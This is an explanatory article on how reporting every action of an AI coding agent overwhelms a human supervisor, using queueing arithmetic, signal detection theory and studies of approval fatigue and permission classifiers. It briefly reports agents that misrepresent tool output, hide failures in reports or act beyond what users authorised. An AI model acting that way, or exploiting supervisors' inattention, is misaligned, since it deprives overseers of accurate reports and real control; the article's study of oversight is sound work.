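# Information overload from reporting every automated action to a human supervisor

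## What it means to keep a supervisor informed

Information overload from automated reporting occurs when a system sends its supervisor, the person responsible for watching it and stepping in when needed, more messages than a person can read carefully. The usual cause is the seemingly prudent policy of reporting every action. Most of the messages concern routine actions that are almost always harmless. The few that concern something else arrive in the same stream and look much the same, so a supervisor who receives every message may end up knowing less about what matters than one who receives a handful.

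The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. The person then watches, and someone has to decide how much to report to them. Designers of cockpits, control rooms and hospital monitors have worked on this problem for decades. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out a task in many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or a command line, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions and can pause at checkpoints for a person's approval.

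### A session of three hundred actions

Coding agents illustrate how many actions a supervisor could be told about. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 working sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average session contained 101 tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command). The median was only 25, but one session in ten had at least 176 and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. In the Claude Code sessions behind *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behaviour from real use, the agent made an average of 52.4 tool calls per session while the user wrote 5.8 messages, or about nine actions for each message.

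Most of these actions are routine. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions from the code-hosting site GitHub, nearly all of them run by its Copilot agent. File operations such as viewing, editing and searching made up 39.9% of tool calls, shell commands 37.4%, and setup and progress tracking 14.2%. In a session of 300 actions, that would be about 120 file operations, 112 shell commands, 43 setup and tracking steps, and 25 other actions.

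Suppose one of the 112 commands deletes a directory of old test data while the developer who set the task is busy in another window. Should the developer get 300 messages, one message, a question before the deletion, a summary at the end, or nothing unless they ask? The deletion is probably fine, since the agent may have created the directory ten minutes earlier, but it may have removed the only copy of something. The line of text on the screen can be the same in both cases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lists "the occasional deleted production resource" among the mishaps that get through when users switch permission checks off.

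### Levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for this choice comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled vehicles and arms, and proposed ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or recommends one, and the person still acts. At levels 5 to 9 the computer carries out the action, and the person has some say in it or hears something about it. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

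| Level | Rule | What happens with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The agent stops and waits for a yes or a no |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in time | The agent announces the deletion and goes ahead after, say, 30 seconds without an objection |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The developer gets one message about the deletion and 299 about everything else |
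| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person if asked | The developer finds out by asking |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The developer finds out if the software rates the deletion worth a message |

The computer has the same freedom to act at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in how it reports to the supervisor. A system that must report every action is at level 7. Selective reporting sends the supervisor reports of only some actions, chosen by a rule, a model or sampling, and so moves the system towards level 9. Keeping the rest available on request adds an element of level 8.

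The 1978 scale does not fit every reporting arrangement. At level 9 the computer chooses what to report, but when a developer sets a rule such as "message me about every deletion", the developer has made that choice beforehand and the software only applies it. The scale has no level for such rules or for reporting a random sample of actions. A system can also operate at more than one level, as when the same agent waits for approval before it deletes anything but reads files without telling the supervisor. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for design, so it would be unfair to fault them for these gaps.

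In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) partly fixed this by splitting the single scale into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A filter that passes five of the 300 actions to the developer is therefore also automation, because it does the supervisor's job of looking through the actions. Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished highlighting, which leaves the raw data in view, from filtering, which removes some of it. A supervisor who relies on a filter therefore has to worry about both the agent and the filter.

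More recent scales for AI agents are based on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to rate risk, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank. An approver authorizes actions in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. The observer role doesn't determine how many messages the user receives, which could be 300 or none.

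Claude Code recently moved from level 5 on the older scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the earlier default, which was to ask the user before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In auto mode, a model called a permission classifier lets a proposed action run, blocks it or passes it to a person. Far fewer actions now wait for the user's answer, which leaves open how much to tell the user about the actions that went ahead.

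### Notices, approval requests, alarms and logs

The deletion could reach the developer in several forms, and they differ in what the reader has to do.

A notice reports an action already taken and needs no reply. The agent carries on whether the developer studies the notice, skims it or ignores it. An approval request holds up the work until the developer allows or refuses the action. An alarm means that something is abnormal and needs a response, such as a temperature outside its limits in a control room or a coding agent's command that reaches outside the project folder. Whoever receives an alarm has to stop other work and find out what is wrong, often before knowing how to fix it.

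A log is a record that the system stores but doesn't send to anyone, so the reader has to go and look at it. Zhu and colleagues note that Claude Code and Codex both write one by default. The log often contains information that no other record does. For example, a coding agent on GitHub submits its work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes with a description, and Richards and colleagues point out that this shows only the result. The log is the only record of which files the agent read, which commands it ran and what it did when the tests failed.

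Findings about approval requests and alarms do not automatically apply to notices. An approval request produces a click and a time stamp, so researchers can measure how often and how quickly people approve. An unread notice produces no data, which may be one reason why so much of the research concerns approval requests and alarms. A developer must still click on each approval request even after they stop reading them, but they can ignore notices for months without any visible consequence. Notices are probably easier to neglect, though each one also interrupts less.

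### Three reasons to inform someone

Knowing that an action happened is only part of knowing what is going on, which human factors researchers call situation awareness. Most follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with examples from cockpits and control rooms. Perception is picking up the relevant facts, as when a pilot reads altitude and heading. Comprehension is combining those facts into an account of what is happening. Projection is predicting what will happen if nobody acts. Comprehension depends on perception, and projection depends on both. In the coding session, the developer perceives that a delete command ran, comprehends that another team's tests read from that directory, and projects that tonight's test run will fail. A stream of 300 notices provides facts to perceive, but the developer still has to work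 out what they mean and what will happen next.

How much of this a supervisor needs depends on the purpose of informing them. One purpose is to let them intervene, so the message has to arrive while they can still change something. For an irreversible action, that means before it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, as classified by the company's model Claude. For most other actions, a message afterwards may still come in time to reverse the damage or stop the next step.

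The same study found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, although experienced users also let it run without any approvals more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found interruptions in 4.5% of turns among open-source developers. Anthropic interprets the difference between newer and experienced users as a shift from approving to monitoring, and argues that oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, and it concedes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. Still, the figures suggest that fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision.

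A second purpose is to help the supervisor understand the work. The developer will have to maintain the code after the session ends, so they need to know that the agent changed the tests and why. For this purpose, the order of events and the connections between them matter more than any single action. Reports don't have to be as prompt, though the developer can gradually lose track of the work if the agent goes too long without reporting.

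Someone may also have to explain the deletion to a customer, an employer or a court, and some laws require records for this reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists legal compliance among the goals that policymakers and companies attach to human oversight, along with preventing harm and putting ethical priorities into practice. Explaining an action afterwards requires a complete and exact record, but nobody has to read it as it grows, so a log works well. Three hundred notices also provide such a record, but they will prove that the developer received a message about the deletion even if the developer had no realistic chance of noticing it. Full reporting can therefore shift blame onto a supervisor without giving that supervisor more control.

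### The case for reporting everything

The best argument for reporting every action is that a filter may lack information the supervisor has. Whether deleting a directory does harm may depend on a colleague's half-finished experiment or a promise to an auditor, and a developer might recognise the directory's name at a glance. When a filter wrongly omits an action, few people notice, because they had no reason to expect a message about it. Under full reporting, anyone can check for gaps by comparing the number of notices with the number of actions.

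The argument gets stronger if the agent picks what to report. A model that wrongly judges a deletion safe will probably also judge it too trivial to report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools and wrote reports that concealed failures. The harness can issue one notice per action without relying on the model's judgement. A separate filter or a fixed rule would also avoid this problem, but it would still lack the developer's knowledge of the context.

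Full reporting is also meant to give the supervisor a continuous picture of the work. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that most activity in flying an airliner is routine and that automatic equipment handles much of it, but he complained that the equipment gives too little feedback. A human first officer who had to hold the controls further and further to one side would say so, while an autopilot makes the same correction silently until it can correct no more. Similarly, in a coding session, reading a file of passwords and contacting an outside server can each be ordinary, so a filter that scores actions one at a time may leave both out of its reports. Someone who had watched the whole sequence would have a chance of connecting them.

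Reports keep a supervisor informed only if the supervisor reads them. The harness can guarantee that a notice about the deletion reaches the screen, but it can't guarantee that the supervisor perceives it, and perception is the lowest of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues hold that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. If they are right, supervisors will skim the reports, which reintroduces the filtering that full reporting was supposed to make unnecessary. This filtering follows no written rule and leaves no record of what the supervisor skipped.

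## The arithmetic of reporting every action: reading time and rare errors

Every message takes time to read, and hardly any of the messages concern a harmful action. These limits would hold even for a supervisor who never got bored or tired. Supervisors may also skim out of boredom or fatigue, and attention declines over a long session.

### Reading time and queues

Suppose a developer needs 20 seconds on average to read a notice and judge whether the action matters, and a coding agent takes 60 actions an hour. Reading one agent's notices then takes 20 minutes of every hour. Utilisation, the share of time a person is busy, is here the message rate multiplied by the average reading time, or 1/3 for one agent and 2/3 for two.

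With two agents the developer still has 20 minutes an hour to spare. Messages have to wait all the same, because they come at irregular intervals and some arrive while the developer is reading another. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from a message's arrival until the reader has dealt with it:

average time to clear a message = s / (1 − utilisation)

where s is the average reading time. For one agent this comes to 30 seconds, and for two agents to a minute. With three agents, 180 messages take up all 3,600 seconds of the hour, and the formula has no finite value. Whenever messages happen to come slowly, the developer runs out of things to read, and there is no slack later on to make up for the lost time. The queue grows without limit unless the developer starts reading faster.

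The model assumes a single reader who takes notices in order, random and independent arrivals, and exponentially distributed reading times, with many short and a few long. If every notice took exactly 20 seconds, the delay with two agents would drop from 60 seconds to 40. Bursts of activity would lengthen the delay. The model also assumes the developer has no other work. Someone who can spare only half of each hour can't keep up with two agents, whose notices take 40 minutes an hour to read. The 20 seconds is only an illustration. At five seconds a notice, the developer could follow more agents, but twelve would still fill the hour.

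Past that limit, the details of the model no longer matter. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for human review of AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, tracks the backlog by adding the review time that new arrivals need in each period and subtracting the time reviewers have. If new arrivals need more time on average than reviewers have, the backlog grows without bound. The four agents in the example produce 80 minutes of reading every hour, so after eight hours the developer is 160 minutes behind. If an agent deletes a directory at that point, the notice appears on the screen at once, but the developer reads it two hours and forty minutes later. An agent that kept running would have taken another 160 actions by then.

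The sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded averaged 101 tool calls. At 20 seconds an action, a supervisor would need 34 minutes to read through an average session and about eight hours or more for each of the longest 1% of sessions.

In practice, people probably spend less time reading each message. With six agents, the developer in the example has ten seconds per message. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that people handling approval requests under this pressure come to rely on proxy signals instead of understanding what they approve. The argument is theoretical, but developers do report strain. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 58% rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, although 83% said that agents reduced their workload.

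A queue of approval requests, unlike a queue of notices, can't grow forever, because an agent that has stopped to wait for an answer sends nothing more. The problem is idle agents instead of stale notices. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question per period. An agent may ask something it could have found in the tests or the issue history, which delays another agent's question that only the person can answer. Agents with other work to do may also ask sooner, which adds to the load.

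### The cost of switching

The 20 seconds covers reading but not the interruption. A developer who was writing code has to find their place again, and one who supervises several agents has to recall what each of them is doing. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), count this context switching as one of four parts of the time a person spends on a robot, along with choosing which robot needs attention, working out what it should do and entering the command. If switching adds ten seconds to each message, it takes two agents to fill the supervisor's hour instead of three.

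Olsen and Wood's evidence on switching is indirect. When they made simulated robots faster, so that each needed attention more often, participants kept fewer going at once (1.6 instead of 4.4). The estimated effort per interaction fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on their scale, as they would expect if part of that effort went into monitoring and switching between robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, also say that reorientation takes time, but they couldn't separate it from problem-solving time in their records of cursor movements.

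Reading notices in batches would reduce the switching. A supervisor who reads sixty notices together once an hour switches tasks once instead of sixty times, but by then the average notice is half an hour old. The supervisor may still be able to understand the work after that delay, but may be far too late to stop it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a similar trade-off in escalation between the burden of interrupting a person and the risk of letting the agent act alone.

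### How many machines one person can supervise

Research on robots and drones describes the same limit as the number of machines one person can handle, which Olsen and Wood call the fan-out. They estimate it by dividing a robot's activity time, which is how long it works usefully after a command, by the time a person spends on each interaction. An agent that sends a notice every 60 seconds, each needing 20 seconds, has a fan-out of three, which matches the queue calculation.

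To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle. The average was 5.1 with robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The controls were the same throughout, so most of the gain came from the robots needing attention less often. The equation worked less well at very low fan-outs, where people spent nearly all their time steering a single robot.

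Cummings and Mitchell argued that this ratio is too optimistic because it ignores the time a machine spends waiting for its operator. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Solving a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were queued behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Counting these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the design. The 36% reduction was for a highly automated version that announced each weapon action and gave the operator 30 seconds to veto it (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale).

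Operators struggled most with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They fixated on the recommendations and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between designs is weak. But the long unnoticed waits are also a problem for the queue formula, which assumes that the reader turns to the next message as soon as they are free.

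A person also cannot work well right up to full utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, 70% is 126 notices an hour, or two agents. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found longer waits at high utilisation, and their simulation matched the data better when it included this effect. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below maximum capacity. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents, with reviewers whose reliability falls as their load rises.

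There is no agreed number of machines that one person can supervise. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports estimates of two to 12 for automated vehicles and robots, and attributes the spread to earlier studies confusing watching with intervening. Its 24 participants watched three to nine simulated cars and passed any problem to someone else. They did best with five to seven. With three, they tended to micromanage and ask for needless handovers. The study's abstract says people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without significant loss, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Participants said clear, timely information from the cars helped them, but too many messages distracted them.

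Much higher ratios are possible if the machines report only when they need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or 43 cars each. The assistants answer requests from the cars and don't monitor them continuously. If each request took 20 seconds and assistants stayed below 70% utilisation, each car could send about three requests an hour. A car that reported every lane change would soon exceed that limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their assistants step in, so nobody outside the industry can work out how busy the assistants are.

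### One message in a thousand

Now suppose the supervisor does have time to read everything, and 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The supervisor then reads an average of 1,000 messages per harmful action, which takes about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each.

Even an imperfect filter changes this a great deal. A filter with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The supervisor would get about 109 messages, 9 of them about harmful actions, and would not be told about the tenth.

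Bayes' rule gives the share for any set of rates. The probability that a flagged action is harmful equals the proportion of all actions that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the proportion that are flagged at all:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

So this filter judges 99% of harmless actions correctly, and still about eleven in twelve of its messages are false alarms.

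| What the supervisor receives | Messages | Harmful actions included | Share that matter | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 56 hours |
| Filter with 10% misses, 1% false alarms | 109 | 9 | 8% | 36 minutes |
| Filter with no misses, 1% false alarms | 110 | 10 | 9% | 37 minutes |
| Filter with 10% misses, 0.1% false alarms | 19 | 9 | 47% | 6 minutes |

Eliminating misses barely changes what the supervisor sees, because it adds only one message. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes nearly half of the messages worth reading. But if the missed action is the deletion of the only copy of something, the filter that sends 110 messages is clearly better than the one that sends 19. A designer could still be tempted to work only on false alarms, because supervisors complain about those and can't complain about an action they never heard of.

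### Why a rational reader stops few actions

In the table, a harmful action counts as reported if the supervisor receives a message about it. But the supervisor still has to recognise the harm, and because a harmful deletion can look just like a harmless one, they have to decide how suspicious an action must look before they treat it as harmful.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, describes this with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before saying yes. Here, saying yes means stopping an action, either by refusing an approval request or by interrupting the agent to investigate a notice.

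The best criterion follows from comparing costs. Let p be the base rate, M the cost of letting a harmful action through and F the cost of stopping a harmless one. Let L be the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the evidence in front of the reader occurs with harmful actions than with harmless ones. Stopping the action has the lower expected cost when p × L × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

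L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

At a base rate of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. If missing a harmful action is as bad as stopping a harmless one, a rational reader stops an action only when the evidence is more than 999 times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the evidence has to be only about ten times as likely.

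To see what this does to the results, take a reader who would judge 84% of cases correctly if half of all actions were harmful and both mistakes cost the same. (In the usual version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, their centres are then two standard deviations apart.) Give this reader all 10,000 actions:

| Cost of a miss compared with a needless stop | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmful actions missed, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 9,990 |
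|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 999 | 9.9 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 times as high | 10 | 5.6 | 157 |
| 1,000 times as high | 1 | 1.6 | about 1,590 |

The reader in the middle row lets through more than half of the harmful actions despite giving full attention and making the best decision each time. Telling them to be more careful would make no difference unless it changed how they weigh a needless stop against a missed harmful action. The organisation may well weigh these differently. For example, a developer loses time with every needless stop, while the damage from a missed deletion may fall on a customer.

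A filter helps because it raises the share of harmful actions among those the reader sees. Among the 109 flagged actions, the odds against harm are about 11 to 1 instead of 999 to 1. With a miss counted as 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the same reader should now stop any action that doesn't look fairly safe. Together, the filter and the reader miss about 1.2 harmful actions instead of 5.6, and stop 54 harmless ones instead of 157.

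That comparison slightly overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes that the reader's judgement is independent of the filter's. Harmless actions that the filter wrongly flags will often look suspicious to a person too. The filter also improves accuracy by adding evidence, not by hiding the other actions. A tireless reader who saw all 10,000 actions with the 109 highlighted could do at least as well, but would need about 55 more hours to read the rest.

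### Experiments on rare targets

Real readers also miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare, though researchers disagree about why. The main experiments tested visual search, where people look for an item in one image after another. They did not test notices or approval requests. In the best-known result, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

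If those rates carried over to messages, a supervisor who read about every action would catch at most seven of the ten harmful ones, since harmful actions are even rarer, at one in a thousand. A supervisor with the filter would do better if they missed fewer than 22% of the nine it passed on. They might miss more, because only 8% of the filtered messages report harmful actions, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared 10% of the time or less.

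The usual explanation fits the theory above. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, describes a consistent finding that rarity leaves sensitivity about the same and mainly shifts the criterion, so people demand more evidence before they say a target is there. In a leading model of the effect, people also have a second threshold for how long to search before giving up, so rarity could shorten the reading time as well. Payoffs matter too, as the formula implies. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminished the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses, and only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also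 raised false alarms.

In several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when the experimenters told them whether their answers were right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their definition of a target as real ones became rarer. Supervisors often do not learn promptly whether a message they ignored mattered, so it is hard to say which experiments better match their situation.

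Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found the effect without giving any feedback and explain it differently. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People again missed more targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Mind wandering was self-reported and can't be randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence about the cause than about the effect itself. If this explanation is right, changing the payoffs would help only to the extent that it kept people's minds on the task.

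### False alarms and misses in alarm systems

False alarms and misses may also affect a supervisor's trust in a filter differently. Researchers on alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (leaving things alone while it is silent). In a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, students did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a second system for faults. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did, and they reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. If the same holds for filtered notices, the 100 false alarms in the example could lead a supervisor to ignore the nine messages that matter and to start checking actions the filter had rightly left out.

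## How repeated messages lose their reader

People rarely judge the thousandth message as carefully as the first, although the calculations so far assume that a supervisor does. They may stop responding to a familiar kind of message, lose attention over a long shift, or learn that the messages almost never matter. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, but all three can apply during a long session of routine messages.

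Most of the evidence again comes from approval requests and alarms, not notices.

### Habituation, vigilance and expectation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a message that keeps coming without consequence. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles, so habituation counts as a simple form of learning. *Learning in Plants*, a review of research on the mimosa, lists its usual features. The response falls fastest over the first few repetitions and then levels off. Weak stimuli and rapid repetition speed up the decline, which also spreads to similar stimuli. A long pause or a strong new stimulus restores the response. A developer who has dismissed forty identical-looking grey dialog boxes will therefore probably give the forty-first little attention, even if it contains a new command.

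Vigilance is the ability to stay watchful for occasional signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to Norman Mackworth's 1948 laboratory experiments, in which people detected fewer brief signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. Since the 1960s, researchers have disagreed about whether people on a long watch get worse at recognising signals or only become more reluctant to report them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites recent work that favours the second explanation. People may also stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who is daydreaming reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from being both more reluctant to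 report signals and worse at recognising them.

Mackworth's signals soon disappeared, so anyone who looked away missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such tasks with screening, where an X-ray or mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. Approval requests also wait for the reader. Notices that scroll past in a terminal window are more like Mackworth's signals, so vigilance research may apply better to notices than to approval requests.

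Learned expectation is people's tendency to require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which professionals were about as prone to it as novices. They also describe experiments that weakened the effect by falsely telling people they had missed targets. The expectation depends on the share of past messages that turned out to matter, so a person can carry it over from earlier work to the first message of the day.

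| Explanation | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | More messages that look alike | Time without them, or a new appearance |
| Vigilance decline | More time on watch without a pause | A break, an interruption or feedback |
| Learned expectation | A smaller share of messages that matter | Experience or feedback suggesting that harmful actions are more common |

Recovery after a break would fit both habituation and vigilance decline, so a cleaner test of habituation is to change only how the messages look. To test for learned expectation, an experimenter would change the share of harmful messages but keep the total number of messages and their appearance the same. If people already miss harmful messages at the start of a session, repetition within that session can't be the reason.

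### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on approval requests in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

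The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

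The testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People might read more carefully if they received fewer requests, but this comparison can't show whether they would.

Testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation, vigilance decline and learned expectation would all produce this decline, but it explains only a small part of the result. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved, or 4%.

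Some of this early failure may still come from repetition before the experiment. Professional testers have probably clicked through thousands of dialog boxes at work, and both habituation and expectation could carry over. Habituation can also set in quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centres after only the second exposure to a warning. But testers may also have failed to understand the command or never intended to read the requests, and shorter sessions would not fix either problem.

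The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most requests, the group with 50 or more requests would contain more people who had never read them carefully. Anthropic didn't report the size of each group or how it chose the moment for the swap.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes an older experiment with a similar design and a similar result. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the content of a dialog box after people had clicked through it many times in quick succession, and only 14% recognised the change at once. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change.

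### How far the result applies

The testers had no code of their own at stake, so their loss from letting a harmful action through, in the formula for a rational reader, was close to zero. Approving everything was a reasonable way to finish the job. Research on browser warnings suggests that having something at stake matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 53% of participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own passwords did so. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through. Developers working on their own projects may well refuse more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

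Real harmful commands, however, are often less obvious than the artificial ones. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that an overeager agent's actions look like reasonable problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorised. Even an attentive developer might approve such an action, so results from the artificial commands could overstate how well people spot harmful ones.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in an announcement explaining why auto mode would become the default. The 89% depends on which dangerous commands were tested. The experiment gave no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every action would have scored 100%. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the announcement the next day, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions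 constantly, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it would let through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a model rated the harm in each one. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. These users did have their own work at stake, but they hadn't been assigned to a mode at random, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

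Even with generous allowances for these problems, it's hard to call human approval a reliable safeguard. If people working on their own code caught dangerous commands at three times the 13.6% rate, they would still approve more than half of them. The comparison with the classifier is weaker evidence of how the classifier would do against a careful reviewer. Anthropic itself wrote in March that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

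### What approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of approval requests, compared with the 93% it reported in March. It argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve reflexively. The rate alone can't show this, because most requests are for harmless actions. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused exactly those would still approve 99.9%.

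The approval rate is also a poor measure of how many harmful actions get through. Suppose two reviewers each see 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and each refuse 290 harmless actions they don't want. One also refuses all ten harmful actions, while the other refuses only one of them. Their approval rates are 97.0% and 97.1%. Someone can tell these reviewers apart only by knowing which actions were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

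The 97% is more useful when compared with other rates. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by habit. Testers who had seen 50 requests refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse requests of any kind.

Changes over time in the same person's approvals could be more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub. A pull request works like a slow approval request, since the change waits for someone to accept it. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The agents' pull requests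 didn't get shorter, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

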